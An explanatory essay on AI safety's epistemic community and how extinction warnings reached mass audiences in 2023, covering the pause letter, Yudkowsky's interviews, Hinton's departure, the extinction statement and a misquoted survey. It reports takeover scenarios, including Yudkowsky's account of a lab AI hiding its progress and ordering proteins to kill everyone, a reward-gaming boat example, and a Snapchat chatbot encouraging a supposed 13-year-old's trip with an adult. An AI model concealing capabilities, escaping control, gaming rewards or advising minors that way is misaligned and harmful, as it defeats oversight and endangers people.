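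In *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (2024), Shazeda Ahmed and four colleagues at Princeton studied how this kind of recruitment worked. Ahmed had often met effective altruists as a graduate student. She told Hendrix (2024), in *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, that some wore the movement's merchandise and said they liked the community but didn't agree with all the ideas. The project began in 2022, when money from a cryptocurrency fortune was flowing into the field, and Ahmed wanted to know how outsiders came to join.

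*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) describes its study as an ethnography, a record of how a group works and talks. The researchers observed the community's forums, forecasting platforms and prize competitions, but did not count recruits. According to Ahmed's summary for a Princeton talk, four practices hold the community together.

*80,000 Hours* is the obvious example of a nonprofit giving career advice. Miles built a small web forum in 2021, a chat server for about a hundred of his financial supporters. A program called Stampy collected questions from under his YouTube videos, members drafted answers, and Stampy posted an answer once enough members had put a stamp on it. Stamps counted for more if they came from members whose own answers had earned many stamps. Since everyone's score depended on everyone else's, Miles fixed the value of his own judgement at one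 as a reference point. The system was an ingenious way to keep up quality, but it also meant that newcomers gained influence by writing what established members already thought was right.

In a June 2022 talk for computer scientists, Gates (2022), a postdoctoral researcher at Stanford, showed a question from Metaculus, a website that pools predictions, about when a "weakly general" AI would be able to pass a version of the Turing test, solve a set of language puzzles, do well on a school mathematics exam and learn an old Atari game. The pooled answer had dropped to 2030 that spring, as companies announced new models. Gates also cited a 2016 survey in which the median machine learning researcher saw a 5% chance that machines better than people at every task would lead to something extremely bad, such as human extinction. From figures like these, a student could conclude that the danger might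 arrive during their own career. Both figures were less reliable than they looked, because the first depended on which four tests someone had picked, and the second relied on people who build AI to predict its effect on humanity, which takes a different skill.

Many safety researchers publish first on LessWrong, a forum that grew out of Yudkowsky's writing, or on its stricter offshoot, the Alignment Forum. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* reports that people must win the trust of existing members to join the Alignment Forum, and that working on alignment for a living is not enough. David Krueger, an academic who studies AI safety, asked researchers outside universities why they avoided ordinary machine learning conferences. A common answer was that they already worked with everyone they wanted to talk to.

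In the autumn of 2022 the Future Fund, a foundation funded by the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, offered prizes of $15,000 to $1.5 million for work that informed its basic assumptions about the future of AI. The competition was partly an invitation to critics, which suggests the community was not closed, although the fund chose the question. FTX went bankrupt before the deadline, and Beckstead, who had helped run the competition, added a note that the prizes would very probably never be paid.

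Ahmed and colleagues conclude that people who share these practices form an "epistemic community", with its own values and ways of deciding what is true. Its members have taken jobs in companies, universities and policy organisations, so its ideas keep reaching public debate even when critics attack them. According to the study, outsiders need to understand how the community's factual claims are connected to its moral convictions before they can evaluate those claims. Ahmed told Hendrix that forum users had advised one another not to mention effective altruism when they presented their projects.

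The study convincingly explains how someone could come to fear AI through friends, forums and job advice. It can't settle whether the fear is justified, since people also learn true things from their friends. It deliberately leaves out AI ethics, so it offers no comparison with that field. One possible comparison is the journal issue in which the study appeared. Jenna Burrell, who co-edited the issue and places herself in the AI ethics community, told Hendrix that its papers had been hard to publish elsewhere, and that their authors then peer-reviewed one another's work. Small fields often do this. The stronger part of the criticism concerns hidden affiliations and how much influence a small group had gained over policy, and better research would not answer either.

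Replies from people who work on AI safety have mostly accepted the description. *Epistemic Norms* complains that Ahmed and colleagues call the community insular without setting any minimum standard for research, and proposes a code requiring researchers to publish their materials and let outsiders verify their results. That would help only if outsiders actually checked. Transformer, which discloses that its main funder is also a leading funder of AI safety, agrees that close friendships and shared offices can let "groupthink" pass for truth. But it also gives the case for working this way. Even the fastest conferences take about three months to publish a paper, and researchers who expect dangerous AI within a few years don't want to wait. *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024), based on interviews with 17 specialists, suggests that the community is less uniform than described. Many gave the traditional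 answer that the main threat is a takeover by misaligned AI, but the interviewer met more opposition to such views than expected.

### Why many avoided a mass audience

The Future of Life Institute had courted publicity since its first open letters, but many others in AI safety were wary of it, most often because they feared their ideas would be distorted. In 2017 Kerry Vaughan of the Centre for Effective Altruism proposed a "fidelity model", which favoured channels that pass on an idea accurately over those that reach the most people. Wiblin defended long interviews on similar grounds. He wanted enough people to be able to repeat the arguments accurately so that the rest of society would not hear only a one-sentence version and think it sounded stupid.

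Ridicule could hurt the field because it needed computer scientists, and most of them already thought it eccentric. In an interview with Transformer, the Harvard researcher Naomi Saphra compared their suspicion to what people feel about "someone who's trying to recruit you to their religion". Gates took care to tell computer scientists that an AI system might harm people the way people harm ants, because they are in the way of some other goal, and not out of malice like the Terminator.

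A second worry was that warnings would speed up the race to build AI. Saying that a technology could take over the world implies that it would be extremely powerful, and some listeners will want to own it. This had arguably happened already. Émile Torres, who worked on AI safety before becoming one of its harshest critics, told Hendrix that Yudkowsky had helped DeepMind get started, and that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, credited Yudkowsky with getting many people interested in general AI. In August 2022 the blogger Scott Alexander set out a related case against treating AI companies as enemies. It held that the leading laboratories at least took safety seriously, and that a campaign to slow them might alienate the field's allies there and let less careful rivals, perhaps in China, take the lead.

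Partisanship was another concern, since a cause that one American party adopts may lose the other's support, as happened with climate change. Later attempts to link "AI safety" with "wokeness" suggest this fear was reasonable. Miles and Greenberg also discussed the unilateralist's curse: when any member of a group can act alone, the most optimistic member in effect decides for everyone. This applies to publicity because nobody can withdraw a video once it has spread widely.

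The case for staying quiet depended on silence keeping the race slow or the companies friendly, but by late 2022 the race was speeding up anyway. Katja Grace, who ran the survey group AI Impacts, replied to Alexander that December, a few weeks after OpenAI released ChatGPT. She argued that people worried about extinction had dismissed the idea of slowing AI down too quickly, and that persuading outsiders was easier than they thought. Once ChatGPT had made AI a subject of everyday conversation, silence could no longer keep it out of the news, and people who said nothing would leave others to explain it.

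Miles moved in the same direction. He told Shapira that he still found the technical questions most interesting, but that the decisions of people and institutions had come to matter more. His videos had therefore become political "with a small p". He saw a similar change at Yudkowsky's institute, MIRI, though he was more hopeful than its staff that researchers could solve the technical problem. He also wondered whether his calm manner had been a mistake, and whether someone should be running around screaming.

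### Bias and surveillance, in passing

Researchers Gates had interviewed said they worried about AI's effects on fairness and privacy, and about algorithmic bias, surveillance, manipulation and military uses, the subjects that dominated news coverage. In a 2022 talk, Gates, who came from the AI safety field, listed all of these on one slide and called nearer-term safety work important, then turned to the risks of very general systems, which fewer people were studying.

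This reasoning was common in effective altruism, where people look for problems where one more worker would make the most difference. It was a fair argument for a computer scientist choosing a research topic in 2022, when few people worked on alignment. But it doesn't show how serious the other harms are, and a listener could easily mistake it for a ranking of harms by seriousness. Harding and Kirk-Giannini also found that researchers across the field often treat work on bias and privacy as marginal.

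The choice of examples also affected what listeners paid attention to. Gates illustrated misalignment with a boat-racing game in which the software learned to circle and collect points instead of finishing the race. Hiring software that learns to prefer men has the same fault, but it has victims, and there is an employer to blame. The boat example is easier to explain and keeps the listener's attention on the technical fault.

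Wiblin's account of his own show suggests another reason for the gap. He thought it had covered AI less than listeners might expect, and had possibly covered pandemics too much. 80,000 Hours now advertises it as a source of conversations about artificial intelligence. He regretted having so few guests who argued that markets were the wrong way to organise something. He said that, as an economist, he seldom found such arguments persuasive and so had trouble choosing people to make them. Much of AI ethics consists of such arguments, about what companies should not be free to sell and who should be able to stop them.

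## How warnings of extinction reached mass audiences in 2023

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and by February about 100 million people had tried it. Anyone explaining how humans could lose control of AI no longer had to ask the audience to imagine a machine that could hold a conversation, because many listeners had now talked to one. Presenters who had never covered AI wanted to know what ChatGPT meant, and some of the people they asked had been warning about extinction for 20 years.

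### A cryptocurrency podcast

Ryan Sean Adams and David Hoffman invited Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, to discuss AI on *Bankless*, their podcast about internet finance. The episode, *We're All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky*, came out on 20 February 2023 and lasted an hour and 38 minutes.

Adams began by asking how worried people should be about ChatGPT. "Zero," Yudkowsky answered, because it wasn't smart enough to do anything really wrong. He was worried about superintelligence, which he compared to a stock market. An ordinary investor can't reliably beat the market's price for Microsoft shares, because the price already reflects everything that investor knows. A superintelligence, he said, would have the same advantage over all of humanity, on every question and in every choice of action. He then described how one might arrive and kill everyone. An AI system in a laboratory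 becomes able to write its own successor, improves quickly and hides its progress. It emails orders to companies that make proteins and pays someone to mix the results, creating microscopic machines that copy themselves and kill everyone at the same moment.

The Bankless hosts abandoned their agenda partway through the episode. In an introduction recorded afterwards, Adams told people not to listen unless they were ready for "an existential crisis". He said he wanted to refute some of Yudkowsky's claims but didn't know enough to disagree. His candor probably attracted more listeners than it put off, but it left them with no way to judge whether Yudkowsky was right. In a later Bankless episode, the economist Robin Hanson, who had long disagreed with Yudkowsky on this question, argued that he was wrong.

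An undated saved copy of the episode's YouTube page from Bankless (2023) shows 294,537 views. LessWrong, Yudkowsky's own community, posted a transcript of the interview because it had "gotten a lot of traction". Even so, its audience had chosen to spend an hour and a half on the subject.

### The pause letter

On 29 March, two weeks after OpenAI launched GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute gave newspapers a story they could tell in a paragraph. It released an open letter asking AI companies to stop training more powerful systems for at least six months. The institute had sent the letter out early on the condition that recipients keep it private until an agreed time. Somebody posted it on social media before then, and people maliciously added false names, according to the institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023). Institute staff had written the letter after consulting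 Stuart Russell, the heads of several AI nonprofits and Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian pioneer of the methods behind modern AI.

Business Insider's early coverage of the Future of Life Institute's open letter reported 1,125 signatures, including those of Elon Musk and Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak. The total eventually reached 31,810. The institute's monthly newsletter had a little over 25,000 subscribers that week (Akhil, 2023, *Future of Life Institute Newsletter*), so without press coverage the letter would mostly have reached people who already followed the subject.

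The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) bases its case for a pause on four questions. The first is about machines flooding the public with "propaganda and untruth", the second about automating away all the jobs, the third about nonhuman minds that might "outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace us", and the fourth about losing control of civilisation. The word "extinction" does not appear, and "existential" appears only in the titles of cited works.

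Parts of the letter could have been written by AI ethics researchers. Its first footnote lists *Stochastic Parrots* directly above Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, though Bender, Gebru and their co-authors soon publicly objected to the letter. Its four questions lead to the claim that such decisions "must not be delegated to unelected tech leaders", an argument about power. Its proposed reforms include watermarks for synthetic media, outside audits, and liability for harm that AI causes. Two days later, the institute added that it was also deeply concerned about discrimination, bias and harm to workers, and that these were "not mutually exclusive challenges".

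Reporters could therefore quote the letter accurately in stories about misinformation, jobs, corporate power or runaway machines. The letter also made a clear demand and set a deadline, so reporters could ask the companies whether they would comply, though no leading company paused.

### *Time* and the White House briefing

Yudkowsky refused to sign the letter. In an essay that TIME published the same day, he wrote that it was "understating the seriousness of the situation and asking for too little". He expected that "literally everyone on Earth will die" if anyone built a superhumanly smart AI under anything like the conditions at the time. He wanted an indefinite, worldwide ban on large training runs. He also wanted governments to track every specialised chip and be ready to "destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike" if a country outside the ban built one, even at some risk of nuclear war.

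Some readers took this as a call for violence, or even nuclear first strikes. Over the next two days, Yudkowsky added notes explaining that he meant lawful force to enforce a treaty, and that the nuclear risk he had in mind was retaliation by the other side. He also wrote that he didn't expect governments to adopt the plan, which described what he thought survival would require. This made the essay a memorable warning, though it was a poor policy proposal.

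It reached the White House within a day. Peter Doocy of Fox News quoted it at the daily press briefing on 30 March (Asher, 2023, *Karine Jean-Pierre laughs as Peter Doocy asks if AI development means*). He asked press secretary Karine Jean-Pierre whether she agreed that everyone on Earth dying "does not sound good". She and others in the room laughed. "It sounds crazy, but is it?" Doocy asked. Jean-Pierre replied that the administration had had a "comprehensive blueprint in place" since October. She was almost certainly referring to the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, which was shaped by the concerns of AI ethics rather than by fears of extinction.

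Doocy had also changed the argument slightly. Yudkowsky predicted that everyone would die if someone built superhuman AI, while in Doocy's version everyone would die unless there was an indefinite pause. Fox News then ran a story about its reporter's question, *White House responds to concerns about AI development*, and the *Independent* put the press secretary's laughter in its headline. Many people must have first come across the claim as an odd moment at a press briefing.

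The briefing came 38 days after the *Bankless* episode. The podcast may have had little to do with it, since the *Time* essay was a reply to the pause letter. But the news coverage certainly influenced later podcasts. Dwarkesh Podcast's *Eliezer Yudkowsky*, a four-hour interview in which the host tried to find reasons why AI might not kill everyone, opened with nine minutes on the essay. "The AI Dilemma", a recorded talk by the founders of the Center for Humane Technology, was also spreading warnings online that spring.

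### Hinton leaves Google

Geoffrey Hinton was harder to laugh at. He was 75 and had worked on neural networks since 1972, when few researchers believed in them. He had shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, for that work. He hadn't signed the pause letter or a second letter, from 19 current and former leaders of an academic AI society, because he didn't want to criticise Google or other companies while he worked for Google. On 1 May, Metz reported in the *New York Times* that Hinton had resigned so that he could speak freely about the risks.

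Hinton's worries in that article come in nearly the same order as the pause letter's questions. His "immediate concern" was a flood of false photos, videos and text. He worried next about jobs, such as those of paralegals and translators. His third worry was a threat to humanity "down the road", from systems that learn unexpected behaviour and that people allow to run code the systems have written. He had once thought machines smarter than people were 30 to 50 years away or more, but the larger language models of the previous year had changed his mind.

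Other outlets followed within hours, and Hinton's third worry became more prominent. He told the BBC that some of the dangers of chatbots were "quite scary", and that they might soon be more intelligent than people (BBC's *AI 'godfather' Geoffrey Hinton warns of dangers as he quits Google*). Fortune (2023) quoted his explanation that copies of one model can learn separately and share what they learn instantly, "as if you had 10,000 people" and each knew whatever any of the others had learned. MIT Sloan reported that on 3 May, at an *MIT Technology Review* conference, he said "I'm sounding the alarm" and called AI an "existential threat". Hinton may have become blunter over those three days, or interviewers may have asked more about the part that surprised them.

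The story appealed to journalists because a founder of the field had quit one of its richest companies to warn the world. Hinton tried to correct part of it, writing on Twitter that he had not left to criticise Google, which had "acted very responsibly", according to DW's *AI 'godfather' quits Google and voices fears about the field* (2023). He also told the BBC that at 75 he felt it was time to retire. Timnit Gebru had left Google two and a half years earlier in a dispute over a paper on language models. Coverage of her departure focused on the company's conduct, while coverage of Hinton's focused on the technology.

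The Decoder (2023) reported on 4 May that Bernie Sanders, Musk and the White House had all contacted Hinton to discuss the risks. His warning also reached people who didn't read about technology. At a conference in Beverly Hills that month, the rapper Snoop Dogg said he had heard that "the old dude that created AI" thought it wasn't safe because AIs had minds of their own, and asked whether he was in a movie. On 27 May Allyn (2023) played the clip on American public radio to introduce an interview with Hinton. By then the story had lost Hinton's points about misinformation and paralegals, and it resembled the plot of the films that AI ethics researchers had complained about in 2020.

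### A one-sentence statement

On 30 May the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, published a 22-word statement calling for "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI" to become a worldwide priority, as it should be for dangers like pandemics and nuclear war. David Krueger, then at Cambridge, had proposed the statement. He later told Canadian legislators that for most of his time in the field the risk of human extinction had been "a taboo topic", which researchers avoided because they feared for their careers.

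More than 350 people had signed the sentence by the first day. Roose (2023), in *A.I. Poses 'Risk of Extinction,' Industry Leaders Warn*, reports that the organisers first showed it to a few prominent researchers, including Hinton, and that it then reached the major laboratories. The signatories included Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Bill Gates, the Democratic congressman Ted Lieu and a former president of Estonia. Musk and Wozniak did not sign this time, nor did anyone from Meta's leadership.

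Dan Hendrycks, the center's director, told Roose that the statement was short because a "menu of 30 potential interventions" would have diluted the message. A single sentence could also unite experts who disagreed about what might go wrong or what to do about it. He added in *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.’s dangers* (Meyer, 2023) that people tend to object to small details in longer texts. Another aim, according to the preamble to the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, was to create "common knowledge" of how many experts took the most severe risks seriously. Researchers who privately worry about extinction may keep quiet, even when they know colleagues who share the worry, if each thinks the others would disapprove of speaking up. A public list of names removes that doubt. Hendrycks called the statement a "coming-out" for industry leaders who had voiced such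 concerns only in private.

Meyer suspected a less flattering reason, that the sentence made the companies' technology sound powerful and committed them to nothing. This fits Altman's behaviour fairly well. He had criticised the pause letter for lacking "technical nuance about where we need the pause", and the new statement had even less nuance but did not call for a pause. But Altman had asked a Senate subcommittee for regulation two weeks earlier, and had supported government licences for the makers of the largest models. Both explanations can be right, since a text designed to offend nobody will be easy to sign.

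### The two texts compared

| | Pause letter, March 2023 | Statement on AI Risk, May 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Harms named | Propaganda and untruth, lost jobs, replacement by nonhuman minds, loss of control | Extinction |
| Comparisons | Human cloning, altering inherited genes, making viruses more dangerous, eugenics | Pandemics, nuclear war |
| Demand | A pause of at least six months, then regulators, audits and liability | That reducing the risk become a global priority |
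| Who should act | AI companies, or governments if they will not | Nobody named |
| Prominent signatories | Musk, Wozniak, Bengio, Russell | Hinton, Bengio, Russell, Altman, Hassabis, Amodei |

The pause letter named a problem, a responsible party (companies in an "out-of-control race") and a remedy, whereas the May statement named only the problem. Its grammatical subject is "mitigating", which doesn't specify who should act. Its organisers also left the cause open, so someone who feared an engineered virus could sign beside someone who feared a machine takeover. Yudkowsky signed it after rejecting the pause letter, as Worley (2023) noted with approval in *Statement on AI Risk*. The statement therefore had the support of both Yudkowsky, who wanted governments to bomb illegal data centres, and the chief executive of OpenAI.

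The comparisons had changed as well. Societies decided to stop human cloning and eugenics. Governments do not expect to abolish pandemics, and they have lived with nuclear weapons since 1945, so they prepare for both through treaties, monitoring and specialised agencies. Comparing AI to pandemics and nuclear weapons therefore suggests managing a danger, which is much easier for a company or a finance ministry to accept than giving up a technology.

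The campaign still acknowledged present harms, but no longer in the text that everyone quoted. The preamble refers to a "broad spectrum of important and urgent risks", and the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) calls it crucial to address the damage AI already does. The press release's headline goes further than the statement, placing the risk "on Scale with Nuclear War", and Roose's article similarly describes a danger "on a par with" pandemics and nuclear wars. The signatories had listed AI, pandemics and nuclear war together as priorities without claiming that the three were equally likely or equally bad, though a hurried reader could understandably have thought so.

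The statement was almost ideal for journalists because it was short enough to print in full and came from the people building the technology. Few industries warn that their own products might kill everyone. Meyer asked the climate campaigner Bill McKibben why he had signed something that might draw attention away from his own cause. McKibben replied that he had watched the world ignore climate warnings 35 years earlier and hoped it might deal with one of these challenges in time.

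### From headlines to governments

Governments had begun to take an interest before the statement appeared. Altman, Hassabis and Amodei met President Biden and Vice President Harris in May, and later that month OpenAI's leaders proposed an international body modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. But the statement changed how officials talked. Jean-Pierre had laughed at Doocy's question two months earlier, but when reporters asked her about the statement, she said that AI was one of the most powerful technologies of the time and that its risks had to be addressed first. Rishi Sunak, the British prime minister, shared the statement on Twitter and wrote that his government was "looking very carefully at this". The following week, it announced that Britain would host a summit on AI safety.

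The AI Safety Summit met at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November. Its purpose was to agree on next steps for the safe development of "frontier AI", according to the UK Government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023). The term refers to the most capable general-purpose models, so the summit's remit covered future versions of GPT-4 but left out most of the systems the public had associated with AI risk five years before. Neither COMPAS nor the face recognition software that led to Robert Williams's arrest was frontier AI. In an open letter before the summit, civil society groups objected to the narrow focus, and Harris made a similar point with a remark about deepfakes.

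On the first day, 28 countries and the European Union agreed to the Bletchley Declaration. UK Government (2023) stressed that both the United States and China had joined. The declaration's strongest phrase, which Chambers quotes, is "serious, even catastrophic, harm". This is weaker than "extinction", but governments had now jointly adopted the vocabulary of catastrophic risk. Under *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit*, developers of unusually powerful systems also have a "particularly strong responsibility" for safety and are asked to be open about how they will prevent "misuse and issues of control", a milder phrase for the loss of control that had been a topic for long podcasts in 2018.

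The second day produced a smaller agreement on testing. The UK Government's *Safety Testing* (2023) lists ten countries, the European Union and ten companies that recognised the importance of working together to test new models. It omits China but includes Meta, which was absent from the May statement, and xAI, which Musk had founded that year.

A minister told the UK Parliament that Britain had also created an AI Safety Institute to test models and do research, and had commissioned a "State of the Science" report on the capabilities and risks of frontier AI. Some of the people behind the spring's letters helped with this work. Bengio, who had advised on the pause letter and signed both texts, led the report. Krueger spent six months helping to set up the institute, according to Mattila's *Preventing Apocalypse or a Political Power Grab?*.

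None of this was binding or required a pause, so companies could go on training larger models while governments learned how to examine them. That suited the signatories of the May statement better than those of the March letter. South Korea agreed to co-host a virtual summit within six months, and France agreed to host the next one in person, so officials would have to return to the subject even if it was no longer in the news.

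## How podcasts and explainers built the case for catastrophic risk

In spring 2023, the public read in headlines that well-known people believed AI might cause a catastrophe. The reasons took longer to explain, and a large audience heard one version of them in "The AI Dilemma", a recorded talk of about an hour by two men known for attacking social media.

### From social media to AI

Tristan Harris was a design ethicist at Google in the early 2010s when he wrote a presentation about how apps compete for attention. It spread widely, and in 2018 he founded the Center for Humane Technology with Aza Raskin and Randima Fernando. According to the center's *The Issues*, most of the harm from social media comes from incentives. A company that earns more the longer people stay will end up with infinite scrolling and red notification badges, even if nobody there wants to make users anxious.

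*The Social Dilemma* (2020), a Netflix documentary with Harris as its leading figure, brought this argument to a wide audience, which Steve Wozniak later put at 100 million people. The film portrayed the algorithm as three men in a control room. Like *Coded Bias*, it blamed companies for systems already in use, but it focused on harm to users in general rather than to the particular people in Buolamwini's work whose faces the software misread.

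In *The AI Dilemma*, the Center for Humane Technology says it turned to AI because people inside the industry came to it with their worries in early 2023. Harris and Raskin gave the recorded version of the talk on 9 March, 20 days before the pause letter and Yudkowsky's essay in *Time*, so they weren't copying either text. The Daily Beast's *The Social Media Panicmongers Have Pivoted to AI* (2023) places the talk a month after the letter, and argues that critics of social media hastily changed their message because they were losing the public's attention to people like Yudkowsky. The dates don't fit that account, though Harris and Raskin may well have wanted attention.

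### The argument of "The AI Dilemma"

The Center counts 3.6 million views of the talk, a large number for an hour of argument. The count doesn't measure how many people watched to the end or believed what they heard.

Harris opened his and Raskin's presentation by saying he felt as if it were 1944 and Robert Oppenheimer had called from the Manhattan Project to say that a world-changing technology was coming, that his colleagues were deploying it dangerously, and that he needed outside help. Harris and Raskin then cited a statistic about extinction and set out three rules. The first was that inventing a technology creates new responsibilities, as mass-produced cameras created a need for a right to privacy. The second was that a technology that confers power starts a race, and the third was that the race ends in tragedy if nobody coordinates it.

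Harris used social media as evidence for the rules. He called it humanity's "first contact" with AI, because the software that picks the next video on TikTok is a simple AI system. Its engineers only wanted to maximise engagement, but he said the result was addiction, shortened attention spans, polarisation and the breakdown of democracy, and that by the time people noticed, politics, journalism and teenagers' social lives all depended on the platforms. He described chatbots and image generators as the second contact, and said society could still act if it did so before becoming equally dependent on them.

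The comparison with social media made an unfamiliar danger easy to picture, since most listeners already had complaints about their phones. But it depends on an accurate account of social media's harms. In Techdirt's *Like The Social Dilemma Did, The AI Dilemma Seeks To Mislead You*, the communications researcher Nirit Weiss-Blatt objected that research on those harms was inconclusive and that Harris treated one cause among many as the only one. If she is right, there is less reason to expect worse from chatbots. The advice to regulate early would still hold, because a product is easier to regulate before everyone relies on it.

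The talk then turned to the race to release chatbots. Facebook took four and a half years to reach 100 million users, and ChatGPT took two months. Microsoft was adding its chatbot to the Windows taskbar, and Snapchat had just put one at the top of users' friend lists. Raskin tested Snapchat's by pretending to be a 13-year-old girl whose new friend, 18 years older, was taking her on a trip out of state. The chatbot said it sounded like fun. When Raskin asked how to make a first sexual experience special, it advised her to wait until she was ready and practise safe sex, then suggested candles or music. This was the talk's most concrete evidence, and it concerned a harm that was already possible.

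To support the claim about sudden capabilities, Raskin went back to the invention in 2017 of the transformer, a design that lets a program learn from text, images or sound by predicting the missing parts. Fields that had needed separate methods could now share one, so progress in any of them helped the rest. Larger models also gained abilities that their makers had not predicted, such as arithmetic, which smaller models could not do. A model that had read many languages but had practised answering questions only in English started answering them in Persian. Raskin also said that AI, unlike nuclear weapons, "makes stronger AI", since models could generate text to train their successors and speed up computer code.

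The examples vary in quality. Raskin described the Persian case carefully, mentioning that the model had already seen other languages. Weiss-Blatt complains about a similar story, involving a Google model and Bengali, that left this out. Harris was less careful when he said that models had "silently taught themselves" research-grade chemistry, since they learned it from what chemists had written. Raskin said that one model understood other people's thoughts almost as well as a nine-year-old, but that rating depends heavily on the test. The warning about speed has held up better. Raskin described a 2021 contest in which professional forecasters expected AI to take four years to score 52% on a set of competition mathematics problems, but it took less than one.

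Harris returned to the nuclear comparison at the end, this time as a source of hope. He said that only nine countries have nuclear weapons because people built institutions and signed test-ban treaties, and he compared releasing AI to the public to testing bombs above ground. He recalled *The Day After*, a television film about nuclear war that 100 million Americans watched in 1983, and the televised discussion that followed it. Raskin wanted a similar discussion with the heads of the AI companies, leading safety experts and civic groups.

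They made the modest demand that companies slow the public release of large language models while research continued, and show that a model was safe before selling it. They also mentioned checks on who gets access to new models, and liability for companies whose models leak. These measures suit the lesson from social media well, but they are a poor defence against extinction. A slower release does little about a system that escapes control inside the laboratory that trains it, as in the story Yudkowsky had told on *Bankless* 17 days earlier.

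### What the talk kept and what it dropped

Much of the talk resembled the campaign against face recognition. Harris and Raskin named companies and products, blamed commercial pressure, and put the burden of proof on the makers. Harris objected to "five people at five companies" deciding for everyone. Crawford had made the same argument about power in 2017.

Harris told the audience, "We're not talking about AI bias and fairness," and he also set aside deepfakes, lost jobs and the "AGI apocalypse". (AGI, artificial general intelligence, means AI with roughly the full range of human abilities.) A picture earlier in the talk showed bias, jobs and transparency in front of a larger monster, which represented AI's growing and spreading capabilities. Raskin had said that tackling social media's problems one at a time would be "whack-a-mole" and would never reach what generated them.

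That argument may be right about harms that the race causes. But the race did not cause every harm, and slowing the release of chatbots would not have helped Robert Williams. The talk also described potential harm to humanity, not harm to specific people like Williams or the women whose faces IBM's product mislabelled. Its evidence was mostly a series of rising curves, whereas *Gender Shades* had measured three products that anyone could test again.

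Ideas about who was responsible for fixing the problem also changed. Buolamwini's audit led three companies to improve their software within months, because each could act alone. Harris described companies as caught in an arms race "not because they want to be", and said none could stop it without the others. A listener persuaded by this would look to treaties and collective agreements more than to lawsuits and boycotts, and would have been receptive to the pause letter, which Harris signed.

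Raskin called the apocalypse a real concern but said they were not there to discuss it. That disclaimer was also hard to take at face value, because the extinction statistic appeared near the start and again before the call to action. By May, Harris was going further. The Daily Beast reports that he compared AI to the ring in *The Lord of the Rings* on a podcast with the conservative commentator Glenn Beck, and heartily agreed when Beck suggested throwing it into the volcano.

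### How half of 162 people became half of AI researchers

Harris told the audience that "50% of AI researchers believe there's a 10% or greater chance" of extinction from failing to control AI. He asked his listeners whether they would board a plane if half the engineers who built it gave it a 10% chance of crashing.

The figure comes from AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022). The survey team wrote to about 4,271 people who had published at either of two large machine learning conferences in 2021, and 738 replied, or 17%. To fit in more questions, the team gave each person only a random selection. One question was about the chance that "human inability to control future advanced AI systems" would lead to extinction, or to a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity. The median answer was 10%. Weiss-Blatt found in the published data that 162 people had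 answered this question. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell pointed out that 81 of them had said 10% or more.

*You Can Have the Blue Pill or the Red Pill* (Harari, Harris and Raskin, 2023) also opened with the aeroplane comparison. Harris and Raskin wrote the essay with the historian Yuval Noah Harari, and the *New York Times* published it on 24 March. Fortune (2023) covered it the same day. The wording of the statistic changed as people repeated it.

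| Version | Whose estimate | Of what |
|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts' question, summer 2022 | 162 authors of conference papers | Extinction or permanent disempowerment, because people cannot control AI |
| Harris and Raskin's talk, 9 March 2023 | Half of "AI researchers" | Extinction, because people cannot control AI |
| Harari and colleagues' essay, 24 March 2023 | Half of "over 700 top academics and researchers" | Extinction or permanent disempowerment, from future AI systems |
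| Harris's Twitter thread promoting the talk, April 2023 | "50%" | "EVERYONE DIES" |

The talk presented the survey's respondents as the whole profession and left out disempowerment, which a person might fear more than extinction. The *Times* essay mentioned both the survey and disempowerment, but gave the wrong number of respondents for this question. It also described them as being "behind the leading artificial intelligence companies", although AI Impacts had chosen them for their conference papers. Its reference to AI systems in general better fits a question that AI Impacts asked another random group, about extinction or disempowerment from AI advances of any kind. The median answer to that question was 5%.

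That lower number is odd, because failure to control AI is only one of the ways AI could destroy humanity, so the broader danger can't be less likely. AI Impacts suggests two explanations. The difference could be chance, since different people answered each question, or it could come from the common tendency to find an event more likely when told how it might happen. If the second is right, a few words of explanation doubled the typical estimate.

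Critics made the sample sound worse than it was. Most of the experts contacted never saw the question, but the Daily Beast reported that only 3% had answered it "at all", as if the rest had refused. A random subset of respondents gives a less precise result than the full group, with a margin of error of about eight percentage points either way at this size, but it isn't biased towards either side. AI Impacts could also check the result against another question, about the long-run effects of AI that outperforms people at every task. On that question, 48% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to an "extremely bad" outcome, with extinction as the example. Nobody mentioned on stage that a quarter of respondents put that chance at zero.

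The phrase "half of the researchers who replied" was accurate, but it is harder to know whether they resembled the 83% who didn't. The aeroplane comparison made matters worse by suggesting that the researchers had knowledge they lacked. An aircraft engineer can point to the part that may fail and the tests it has been through, whereas the survey respondents had to give a number without being given a mechanism or a date.

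When the technology journalist Kara Swisher challenged Harris about the survey in an interview, he replied, "Don't trust one survey." A few weeks later, he cited the survey at the start of the *Times* essay.

### The surveyors and their critics

AI Impacts repeated the survey in October 2023, with responses from 2,778 authors from six publication venues. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues reported the results in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. Depending on the question's wording, 38% to 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as extinction. The larger sample resolved the complaint about size, but the complaints about the questions still applied.

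Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the survey's questions and declined to take part. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, he said that many came from a "doomer" perspective, and that some required people to assume that machines would one day outperform humans at everything. Tim van Erven of the University of Amsterdam took part and regretted it, because the survey didn't specify how extinction would happen. Margaret Mitchell, whom Google had dismissed in 2021, noted that the six venues did not include the ethics conferences FAccT and AIES. Others pointed to money from funders linked to effective altruism.

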